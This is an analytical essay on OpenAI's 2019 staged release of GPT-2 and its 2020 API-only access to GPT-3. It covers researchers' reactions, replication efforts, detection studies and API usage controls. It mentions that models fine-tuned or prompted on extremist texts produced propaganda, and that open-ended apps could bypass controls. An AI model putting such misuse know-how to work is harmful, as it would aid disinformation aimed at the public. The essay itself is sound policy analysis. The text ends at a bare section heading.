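# OpenAI's GPT-2 staged release and GPT-3 API as precedents for structured access

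## Why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers build one by training a neural network on a large body of text, adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model.

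In 2019 AI researchers routinely published a model along with the paper that described it. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane traces this practice to the needs of science. Other researchers can check a claim about a model only if they can run it, and no written description is as exact as the model itself. Careers in the field also depend on conference papers, which give authors credit for their ideas but no control over how others use them.

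Two documents from 2018 prepared the way for a break with this habit. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether researchers should withhold or delay some findings for security reasons, as computer security researchers do when they keep a flaw secret until the software's makers have fixed it. Three of the 26 authors worked at OpenAI, a San Francisco company that aims to build AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it wrote in the second document, its Charter of company principles, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

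Neither document settled what a lab should do with a particular model. Brundage and colleagues listed options for study, including "central access licensing", under which customers use a system through its provider without receiving the technical details. They also doubted that limits on diffusion would hold, since researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. They warned labs against citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial, and wrote that a lab that chose to publish less should give its reasons in public.

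### The reasons OpenAI gave in February 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It had trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the text of 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more, but it was far from reliable. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit, and it could do badly on technical subjects. OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the training data.

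The announcement gave four examples of malicious use: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing (deceptive messages meant to extract passwords or money). People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI argued that a system like GPT-2, together with recent advances in synthetic images, audio and video, would make fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper to produce.

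OpenAI acknowledged that some other researchers could rebuild GPT-2 and publish the result. It believed that withholding the weights would reduce the number of organisations that did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications of such systems. A fair assessment of the decision therefore depends on how long it delayed others and what people did with that time.

The company also called the decision an experiment. It was "not sure that it is the right decision today", but it thought AI researchers would eventually need publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what to publish and when. Biologists and computer security researchers had debated such norms for years, and OpenAI hoped GPT-2 would give AI researchers a concrete case to discuss.

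The case for withholding GPT-2 focused on fake text because holding a model back makes a difference only where it can do something that available models cannot, and for GPT-2 that was writing. Large language models have other troubling uses. Shevlane gives the example of surveillance, since a model that sorts and summarises text can help a government read its citizens' messages. But withholding GPT-2 would have done little to prevent this, because models that were already public, such as Google's BERT, were about as good at those tasks. The list of feared misuses therefore did not cover everything that might go wrong with the model.

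### How the decision looked from inside

Shevlane, who proposed the idea of "structured access" in 2022, used interviews to reconstruct why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Structured access means controlled interaction with an AI system, so GPT-2's release does not count as an example. The thesis draws on 42 interviews, most about an hour long, with 37 people in universities and companies between 2019 and 2021. The interviewees, most of whom are given pseudonyms, are not a random sample. Shevlane met some at conferences and sent bulk emails to people who had written conference papers, most of whom never replied. Those who did reply were probably more interested than their colleagues in AI risk and publication questions.

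The thesis includes a statement of conflicts of interest. Shevlane joined DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, in April 2022, after finishing the draft but before making some additions that examiners and a supervisor had asked for. Four interviewees worked at DeepMind or elsewhere in its parent company, Alphabet. But the account of OpenAI's decision comes from OpenAI staff.

The main source for this account is a senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron. Cameron recalled that people around the company tried GPT-2 as it improved during 2018 and began to describe it as "deep fakes for text". Some urged OpenAI not to release anything before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used GPT-2 on a laptop in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted the results to colleagues and noted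 how many attempts each had taken. Some had taken only one, and alarm within the company grew.

Alarm was only part of the reason OpenAI withheld the model. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding it was also "a symbolic thing", a chance to depart from the default while little was at stake. Progress was fast, Cameron argued, and if the field did not start changing its norms while the idea still seemed like a joke, it would not be ready in five years, when the matter would be serious. Robin, a member of OpenAI's policy team, also spoke of "some symbolism".

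The third consideration was competition from Google. In January 2019, a Google team published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's, and listed generating "realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that Google was close to the same ability and would not be especially cautious in releasing it. They wanted to frame the discussion before somebody else did, and being first let them do so. Shevlane observes that a lab hoping to slow the spread of an ability must have it first, because once another group releases a similar model, there is nothing left to hold back.

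OpenAI's announcement didn't mention this last motive, but the rest of Cameron's account fits the public record fairly well. Cameron was speaking in 2020, after a year of argument over the decision, and had some reason to remember it as far-sighted. But OpenAI was already talking about setting a precedent in 2019, when Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need "historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that where none existed OpenAI had to generate its own evidence (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

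### Four steps in nine months

The February announcement contained no schedule. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, so an outsider could well have assumed that it would release only the small model. OpenAI first stated a policy of "staged release" in May 2019, in an update to the same web page. It defined the term as the gradual release of a family of models over time, with pauses in which people could assess the models' properties, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each step. OpenAI announced the second release in the same update, three months after the first.

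| Release (2019) | Parameters | First announced as | Share of full size | What else OpenAI made available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 117M | 8% | Paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355M | 345M | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes; a baseline analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774M | 762M | 50% | Technical report; a template agreement for sharing models between organisations |
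| November | 1.5B | 1.5B | 100% | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

The scheme assumes that a larger model is more dangerous than a smaller one of the same family, and that people's use of the smaller one gives some warning of how they would use the larger. OpenAI could not take back weights once people had downloaded them, so its control over GPT-2 lay almost entirely in choosing when to publish the next size. It released the code and model under a standard open-source licence, with an added request that people use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output. Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce that request, and Robin said in 2021 that such terms are not practically enforceable around the world, for example against authoritarian governments.

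OpenAI named the factors behind its choice in May. It had considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human work this still took, and how soon other groups were likely to build and publish something comparable. It had also looked at evidence of actual use and asked experts what other uses it might be missing. It took demonstrations into account too, including one in which its own staff fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a narrower body of text) to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating and product category. OpenAI weighed these factors against demand for the model for beneficial purposes, and it took outside advice. It judged the new model riskier than the one already public but much less risky than the full version, and believed that many others could already train an equivalent. OpenAI did not rank the factors in its update and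 remained uncertain about some of them.

By August, OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use and several useful applications, including code completion, grammar help and question-answering for medical assistance. It released the half-size model and said it planned to publish the full version within a few months, unless a research partner's findings or malicious use of the new release changed its mind.

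By November, the original case for waiting had weakened because other groups had released larger language models. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The last step therefore had more to do with testing a norm for releasing models than with protecting people from GPT-2.

### What OpenAI learned on the way

The pauses between releases were justified only if someone used them for research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reported the results of that research, first in August and then in a version revised for the final release. The paper was OpenAI's account of its own decision, though outside researchers supplied part of the evidence.

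Those researchers belonged to four institutions that received the full model before the public did, under a non-commercial legal agreement. According to OpenAI, Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined what extremists could do with GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning. When OpenAI summed up its findings in November, it used outside results from Cornell and Middlebury but relied on its own staff's work for bias and detection.

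#### Credibility

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell first compared GPT-2's articles with real ones. In one group of readers, 72% judged the synthetic articles credible, against 83% for *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the samples, as a disinformation team would, so the 72% reflects GPT-2 with a human editor more than the model alone.

A later Cornell survey compared three sizes of the model, with 200 respondents for each. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the 355M and 774M models was statistically significant, but the difference between the 774M and full models was not, so the survey is not firm evidence that readers found the full model more credible than the one half its size.

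OpenAI took the small second gap as a reason to publish the full model. That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since the last step would add little to what people could already do. But by the same numbers, most of the measured gain in credibility had reached the public in August, when OpenAI released the 774M model. A developer that judges each step only by what it adds to the previous one can release the full model without ever having judged the combined effect of all the steps acceptable. Misuse also depends on more than credibility. A larger model might need fewer attempts to produce each usable text, which would matter a lot to a spammer, and a survey of readers cannot measure that.

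#### Extremist propaganda

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist texts. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. Automated detectors did poorly on the output, although the researchers thought the detectors' results could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that text was being generated by machine. The study showed that a determined group could produce propaganda this way, but not whether any group was doing so or would find machine-written propaganda more useful than its own. It also drew attention to a risk specific to publishing a model's weights, since anyone who has them can retrain the model for a purpose its developer would have refused.

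#### Detection

OpenAI built its own detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model for analysing text, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the human-written web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector was right about 95% of the time. Its accuracy depended heavily on the sampling method, the user's setting for how GPT-2 chooses among likely next words, and a detector trained on a mixture of methods was more reliable. Text from larger models was harder to detect.

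OpenAI considered a rate of 95% too low for a detector to be used on its own, and in August it had estimated that the likely requirement was between 99.9% and 99.99%. For example, if one post in a hundred on a social network is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text, then among a million posts it will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic ones but wrongly flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones. About five of every six flagged posts would be human-written. With 99.9% accuracy, the number of wrongly flagged posts falls to 990. OpenAI recommended combining detectors with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as the account that posted a text. It published the detector so that others could study it, but conceded that this would also help people evade it.

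#### Bias

The work on bias was the least formal. OpenAI's staff gave GPT-2 prompts that touched on gender, race and religion, generated at least 100 outputs for each prompt and read them for patterns. They described the biases they found in a model card, a short public document on a model's properties and limitations. OpenAI called the probes "not comprehensive" and asked for common standards, since researchers had no agreed way to study or compare such biases. Staged release was less useful against bias than against deliberate misuse, because a biased model can do harm even when its user doesn't intend any, and the smallest version was open to everybody from the first day.

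#### Misuse

OpenAI looked for the misuse feared in February and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, in which attackers send many messages and expect few replies. They had found no one writing code or instructions for this, and no actual cases.

A search of this kind finds people who discuss their plans where researchers can look, or who leave traces that investigators can connect to the model. A state propaganda agency or a competent criminal would do neither. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that a motivated group could build its own model without waiting for a release. The other findings weaken the evidence further. If readers believe GPT-2's articles nearly as often as they believe the *New York Times*, and the best available detector makes too many mistakes to work alone,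 then successful misuse would look much like ordinary human writing, and an observer would expect to miss most of it.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's head Sam Altman (2026) called the nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights a "misplaced worry". But he credited it with leading the company to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successively stronger systems and learning from how people use them. Altman was drawing on seven years of experience with much stronger models, while OpenAI's staff in November 2019 had nine months of observation. For the first six of those months, the company had released nothing larger than the 355M model.

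## How researchers reacted to GPT-2 and how soon they copied it

OpenAI had asked for a debate about publication norms, and one began the same day. Academics in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produces language models, were mostly hostile, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, wrote the essay a day after the announcement and was himself undecided. Some critics denied that GPT-2 was special, and others disliked the way OpenAI had announced it. The more serious complaints were that somebody would soon copy the model anyway and that researchers needed it to build defences.

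### Was GPT-2 a breakthrough?

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, wrote on the blog Approximately Correct that GPT-2 was good work but "straight down the middle of the mainstream NLP research". Lipton thought tens of equally strong labs might have produced it within a month or two, and so could not see what OpenAI gained by withholding it. Lipton had trained a model to imitate individual product reviewers in 2015 and did not dismiss the danger, and allowed that OpenAI's worries might be sincere. Anima Anandkumar, another researcher, accused the company of using those worries as clickbait.

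One critic joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8 points of perplexity, and added, "So it's dangerous now." Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of ten is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered the joke in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). GPT-2 had indeed lowered the record on the Wikipedia articles only from 18.3 to 17.48, but the earlier model had trained specifically on that material and GPT-2 had not. On LAMBADA, a test that requires a model to use the wider context of a long passage, the record fell from 99 to 8.6, compared with about 1 to 2 for people. Zelikman agreed with the critics that most of the gain came from more data and computing power, but thought it worth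 knowing what familiar methods could do with more of both.

Ryan Lowe of McGill University, a former OpenAI intern, said in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that he was "pretty shocked" to read GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. In late 2016, he had searched a dialogue model's output for a single plausible sentence.

OpenAI and its critics were partly judging GPT-2 by different standards. Researchers tend to judge a paper by whether its method is new, and GPT-2's was not. OpenAI based its case for withholding the model on how well it wrote, which was a real advance. Shevlane adds that calling a model dangerous is hard to separate from claiming credit for it, since a powerful new ability usually supports both claims. Academics already thought that company labs received too much credit for shared progress, and many saw OpenAI's warning as another attempt to get it.

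### Journalists before scientists

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists, who agreed to publish nothing before a set time. Matt Gardner, an NLP researcher, complained that reporters had seen the large model but no researcher Gardner knew of had. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, which collected such reactions, criticised OpenAI for sending reporters an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. Many headlines presented GPT-2 as known to be dangerous, though OpenAI's representatives said they had never meant to present it that way.

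Researchers had a professional reason to dislike the publicity around GPT-2, since many of them believe that exaggerated coverage raises expectations the field cannot meet and that funding then dries up. OpenAI was also raising capital in 2019, which made the publicity look self-interested.

Jack Clark of OpenAI replied on Twitter that the company wanted exactly this conversation, including about who should assess a model's risks and how. Robin, from the policy team, told Shevlane that AI researchers were key to deciding what to publish but were not clearly the people who had to solve misuse. On that view, the warning had to reach a wider audience. Zelikman also defended the publicity, arguing that an open-ended refusal to publish would put more pressure on lawmakers than a delay of a few months.

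None of this explains why OpenAI could not have given researchers the same demonstration it gave journalists. One researcher on Twitter thought OpenAI had made the right decision but explained it to the wrong audience. That mistake was damaging because OpenAI's plan depended on other researchers' cooperation.

### What a delay could achieve

An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 in a month or two. Howard estimated that a copy would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so a copy would need about 80 chips for a month, or ten rented servers at $7.34 an hour each. A group willing to train for ten months could instead buy eight chips and a machine to hold them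 for about $20,000.

Howard expected this to give the public at least a couple of months to prepare. He did not want AI researchers to accept the equivalent of zero-day attacks, which in computer security exploit a flaw before defenders have had time to respond. But $100,000 would not deter a foreign government that wanted to influence an election, though it would deter small organisations that might help to expose such a campaign. Howard finished the essay without deciding whether OpenAI should release the model.

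Zelikman accepted much of this, agreeing that a copy would probably appear online within months and that the governments and corporations with most to gain could pay for their own. Zelikman still backed OpenAI, arguing that even a short delay gave lawmakers some opportunity to respond. Zelikman also suggested giving the model to some non-profit institutions under contract for specific research.

Hugh Zhang had argued the opposite in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, where he was an editor. Zhang wrote that if OpenAI really thought GPT-2 was dangerous, it should commit to publishing the model on a specific date soon. Zelikman would also have accepted a fixed delay if there was some reason to believe that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in that time.

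They disagreed more deeply about what protects people from fake text. Zhang argued that deceptive technologies, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once people know what they can do, unlike destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons. Stalin could deceive people by erasing enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because the public knows about it. Zhang expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way.

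Zelikman replied that people mainly inform one another through language and use pictures to support what they say. The worst danger, Zelikman argued, was astroturfing, in which an operator fakes popular support by posting thousands of short, varied comments. To stop it, websites might have to verify every user's identity, which would threaten online anonymity.

Zelikman's argument is stronger. Readers who know that some comments are fake still cannot tell which ones, and if they distrust all of them, they will ignore real people too. Zhang's argument also gives only limited support for publishing the weights, since OpenAI's samples and the headlines had already spread awareness. However, Zhang also argued that applications built on open models reach people who never read research blogs, and that other scientists need the model to check a lab's claims.

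### Grover and the case for defence

In late May 2019, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, put the defence argument into practice. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a family of models similar to GPT-2 but trained on news articles and designed to write fake ones. A user could steer Grover with a headline and a web address. Readers rated its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

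The team then adapted Grover to detect fake news. It could tell Grover-written articles from real ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. The team concluded that the best defence against a strong generator was the generator itself, and that releasing such models was therefore important.

Rowan Zellers, the lead author, developed the case for release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). Zellers argued that existing generators could not yet do much damage, because a propagandist needs close control over the message and would still have to put in a lot of human labour. The largest Grover model had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary would probably build a bigger one, and researchers needed the weights to prepare for that. Zellers considered letting researchers query a model without seeing its weights, but thought this would either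 fail to prevent misuse or hinder research.

The team published its training code, detectors of every size and the smaller generators. It gave the largest generator to more than 30 research teams that applied. The vetting was light. Zellers told Shevlane that it involved Googling the applicant's name, and that a university address might help.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined how publication can help both the people who misuse a technology and those who defend against it. Which side gains more depends partly on whether an adequate defence exists and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway. In computer security, disclosing a flaw often favours defence because the software's makers can repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed their optimism about publication from computer security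 and could not assume that disclosure would favour defence in their own field.

A detector like Grover protects readers only if websites run it on what people post, pay for it and persuade users to accept it, and better generators may eventually defeat it. At 92% accuracy, Grover would also give a website even more false alarms than OpenAI's detector, which was 95% accurate. Shevlane asked Zellers why publishing a generator with its detector was safer than handing the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that nobody should give everyone machine guns, but said researchers should be able to study them.

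That answer supports the team's initial decision to restrict its largest generator to researchers better than it supports open release. The experiment is good evidence that people who build detectors benefit from having a strong generator, but not that everyone else should have one.

OpenAI later cited Grover as an example of similarly cautious release, which is only partly fair. Grover's release sizes matched OpenAI's, but the risk was not the same, because anyone with the money could use the published code to train a large model, and Grover was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news. In September, Zellers and colleagues published the largest generator too, explaining that other large language models were public by then and that they saw little harm in releasing theirs.

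### The copies

| 2019 | Model | Builders | Parameters | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Leahy's copy | A student in Munich | 1.5B | Withheld |
| August | OpenGPT-2 | Two students at Brown University | 1.5B | Published |
| September | CTRL | Salesforce | 1.6B | Published |

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Leahy distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding the model out of greed. The secrecy also attracted him because it made copying GPT-2 "much cooler". Leahy told Shevlane that the project took around 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing, which Google supplied free.

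Leahy emailed OpenAI and by the next day was on a call with Clark and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, referring to Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. This moved Leahy somewhat, but he still leaned towards publishing.

Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then made a different argument. He did not think releasing this model would do much direct harm. But he argued that someone would eventually build a dangerous system, and that by then labs would need to be able to delay a release without being mocked or overtaken. Leahy immediately reversed his decision because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break such a norm.

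The copy was poor. In *Addendum* (2019), Leahy admitted that he had mixed training and test data in the original evaluation. With OpenAI's help, he obtained a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, against 8.6 for GPT-2 and 99 for the record that GPT-2 had broken. He doubted that the model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, though it might have saved someone else some computing. He kept it private to avoid undermining his message. Withholding it therefore prevented little misuse, but an argument about norms had persuaded him when warnings about GPT-2 had not. His failure is also evidence against the claim that copying was easy, since he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, although Zellers thought another month and more data would have fixed most of the problems.

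Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown, made the first successful copy. They published OpenGPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI announced the half-size model. On most tests it did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the half-size one. They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice but received no reply, and they did not discuss the release with OpenAI's policy team.

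Their blog post, subtitled *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, originally said the project had used $500,000 worth of free computing. After a reader asked whether "you can too" applied only to people with half a million dollars to spare, they removed the figure as misleading. They had trained ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could replicate GPT-2 for under $10,000, though this assumes the first attempt works.

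Salesforce published CTRL in September. Its users could specify the kind of text they wanted, including posts in the style of Reddit's conspiracy forum, whereas critics had said that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to a propagandist. Salesforce asked users not to promote violence or hatred, but acknowledged in its paper that this request "has no legal force".

The company's researchers argued that release would help others build defences and that scientists could not be expected to restrain themselves. In a companion paper, they put the cost of training GPT-2 at $250,000 and of adapting Google's BERT to a new task at $3. They reasoned that governance should not centre on a model's original makers, since others could change a published model so cheaply. Robin at OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion, that if training is expensive and adaptation is cheap, a lab that publishes its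 weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use them.

Salesforce also said it had sought outside review from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* presents the CTRL decision as a trial of the Partnership's work on publication norms. A staff member gave Shevlane a more modest account, in which the Partnership's own staff signed non-disclosure agreements and supplied a list of questions, such as why the researchers might, in a year's time, regret publishing. They did not consult member organisations or recommend release. Salesforce answered the questions internally and kept the answers confidential.

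#### Why Google paid

Google's cloud service hosted all these projects and Grover. Leahy's first allocation of chips had too little memory for the full model, and he had nearly given up when Google staff asked him for feedback on the hardware. When they heard what he was attempting, they offered him a much larger system.

Gokaslan explained the commercial motive to Shevlane. Programmers have to tailor the code for a large model to particular chips, and for a time a model like GPT-2 was much easier to train on Google's TPU chips than on NVIDIA's. Every paper based on TPUs was advertising for them, and companies that wanted to build on the work would have to pay Google to use TPUs. But the Google team asked the Brown students to publish quietly because it did not want headlines about giving away "dangerous compute".

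This explanation comes from a beneficiary, not from Google, but it fits NVIDIA's behaviour. In August, NVIDIA published code for training large language models on its chips. It had used the code to train Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Both companies had reason to make GPT-2 easier to copy, whatever they thought of OpenAI's decision.

### The labs that held back

NVIDIA did not publish Megatron's weights. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. Hugging Face, which normally favoured openness, trained its own version of GPT-2 and promised in May not to release a larger model than OpenAI had. One Hugging Face employee said this was only fair, since the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that it expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of fake news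 but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard had a 1.4-billion-parameter model by June and did not publish it either.

Some companies remained cautious after OpenAI released the full GPT-2. In early 2020 Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion. Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to concern about generated text. But Cameron had a motive to see OpenAI's influence, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers involved. The companies may also have had commercial reasons to keep expensive models to themselves.

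Shevlane suggests that companies found it easier to hold back because their managers can block a paper and their policy, legal and publicity staff worry about its effects. Universities have little power to stop a researcher from publishing, and more than half the papers at major AI conferences come from universities alone.

Some people wanted an agreed procedure instead of this informal deference. Lowe wrote that researchers "really, really" needed to discuss standards for ethical release, as Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* reported. In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner for researchers and corporate managers to discuss whether company labs should check papers for possible malicious uses before publication. The guests disagreed, but one of them, who had recently designed a major lab's review process, left intending to look into adding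 such a check.

### A delay of four to seven months

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. The thesis does not derive this range, but it may reflect when similar models became available. Nearly four months after the February announcement, anyone who could pass for a researcher by email might have obtained the largest Grover. OpenGPT-2, the closest match, appeared after six months, and by the seventh month CTRL and Grover were both open to everyone.

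That is longer than the month or two that critics had predicted, partly because copying was harder than they thought and partly because several groups with large models chose not to publish them. But the estimate applies only to people who had to wait for a download, since a government could have trained its own model from the start. The cost of copying also kept falling, and by 2024 training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

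OpenAI gave researchers so little access to GPT-2 that they copied it sooner. Zellers told Shevlane that his team had asked to study the model and that OpenAI offered only a demonstration of a middle-sized version, without the weights. The team needed to change how the model chose among likely next words, because OpenAI's simple method produced text that was unusually easy to detect. It could not do this with the access offered, so it built Grover. Gokaslan and Cohen had also failed to get access to study GPT-2, and they hoped an open copy would give researchers a standard to compare later models against.

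Better access might have satisfied two of the groups that published their own models, but it would not have stopped Leahy or removed Google's reason to sponsor copies. Shevlane says access was limited because OpenAI did not trust university labs to keep the weights safe. Each of OpenAI's four research partnerships had required lengthy negotiation, and in 2019 the company had no system that let large numbers of outsiders experiment with the full model while the weights stayed on its servers.

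## Why OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API

OpenAI had such a system by June 2020. It kept GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on its own servers and let users send text and get text back through an application programming interface, or API. Because software can use an API, other companies could build GPT-3 into their products without holding its weights.

### What GPT-3 could do that GPT-2 could not

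GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, but it had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion and took over 100 times as much computation to train. Its training text came to 570 gigabytes, up from 40, according to the workshop report *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

The larger model, GPT-3, could pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user types in. To get a translation, a user might write "Translate English to French", give "sea otter" with its French equivalent, and then type "cheese". Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, usually with 10 to 100 examples and no further training. On a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, matching the best model that had been trained for the task and also had to answer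 from memory. On a test of answering questions in conversation, it scored 85, compared with 55 for GPT-2. It still did poorly on some reading tests and at judging whether one statement follows from another.

An API was practical for GPT-3 because a well-chosen prompt was often enough to get interesting results. With GPT-2, users had often needed to fine-tune the model, and in 2019 they could do that only with the weights.

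Prompting was often enough for misuse too. The Middlebury researchers who had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts were among the API's first academic users. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), they reported that prompts could get GPT-3 to imitate threads from a neo-Nazi forum or answer questions as a QAnon believer would.

### OpenAI's reasons, and how the API began

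When it launched the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller ones could afford an API. Finally, OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily, because it could start with a few users and change their access if an application proved harmful. It contrasted this with GPT-2, noting that misuse is "difficult to prevent once a model is open sourced".

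Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, described a less orderly beginning. The researchers finished GPT-3 long before they published anything about it. They delayed the paper by some months because they worried it would speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. They then published what Cameron called "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, with no blog post to advertise it.

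Around January 2020, some of OpenAI's researchers built an API for their colleagues because they had noticed that they learned more about a model when more people in the company played with it. Staff soon began to think the API might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron admitted to "a slight incentive to try and make some money".

The API drew more attention to GPT-3 than its dull paper had. In mid-July, early users began posting demonstrations online, and the most popular showed GPT-3 writing working software. Willison (2020) described "some ridiculously cool demos". Searches for GPT-3 peaked that month, nearly two months after the paper appeared.

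Cameron's account suggests that the API began as a research tool and became a business, with control over misuse as an added benefit. OpenAI later admitted that it had first seen GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact" and had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. But control over misuse was still a real reason for the API. Robin, from the policy team, saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2", and OpenAI put a good deal of work into the controls.

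### How the controls worked

OpenAI first controlled access to the API with a waiting list. On 11 June 2020 it opened the API to selected users as a private beta, which was free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Connections seem to have helped people get in, since one researcher complained on Twitter about having no access and the next day thanked OpenAI's chief technology officer for granting it. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries. By March 2022 it supported 152 countries, which did not include China or Russia.

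#### Rules and review

OpenAI said at launch that it would cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing. The rules became more specific with experience, as the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shows. In February 2021 the company clarified that it did not allow tweet and Instagram generators, and in March it added detailed requirements for particular uses. In November it listed nine kinds of banned content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. It banned adult material because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

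Until late 2022, a developer also needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application. Reviewers asked who would use it, how risky it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. They paid particular attention to how open-ended it was, because an application that passed any prompt straight to GPT-3 would give its users full use of the model and let them bypass the other controls. Developers could reduce this risk by limiting the length of the text or having a person check it. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, the example application answers questions only from a file of prepared answers. OpenAI's guidelines put this kind of application in the "Almost-always approvable" class, though reviewers still judged each case separately. After approval, OpenAI's staff sometimes asked for test accounts and tried to misuse the application.

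#### Monitoring, quotas and withdrawal

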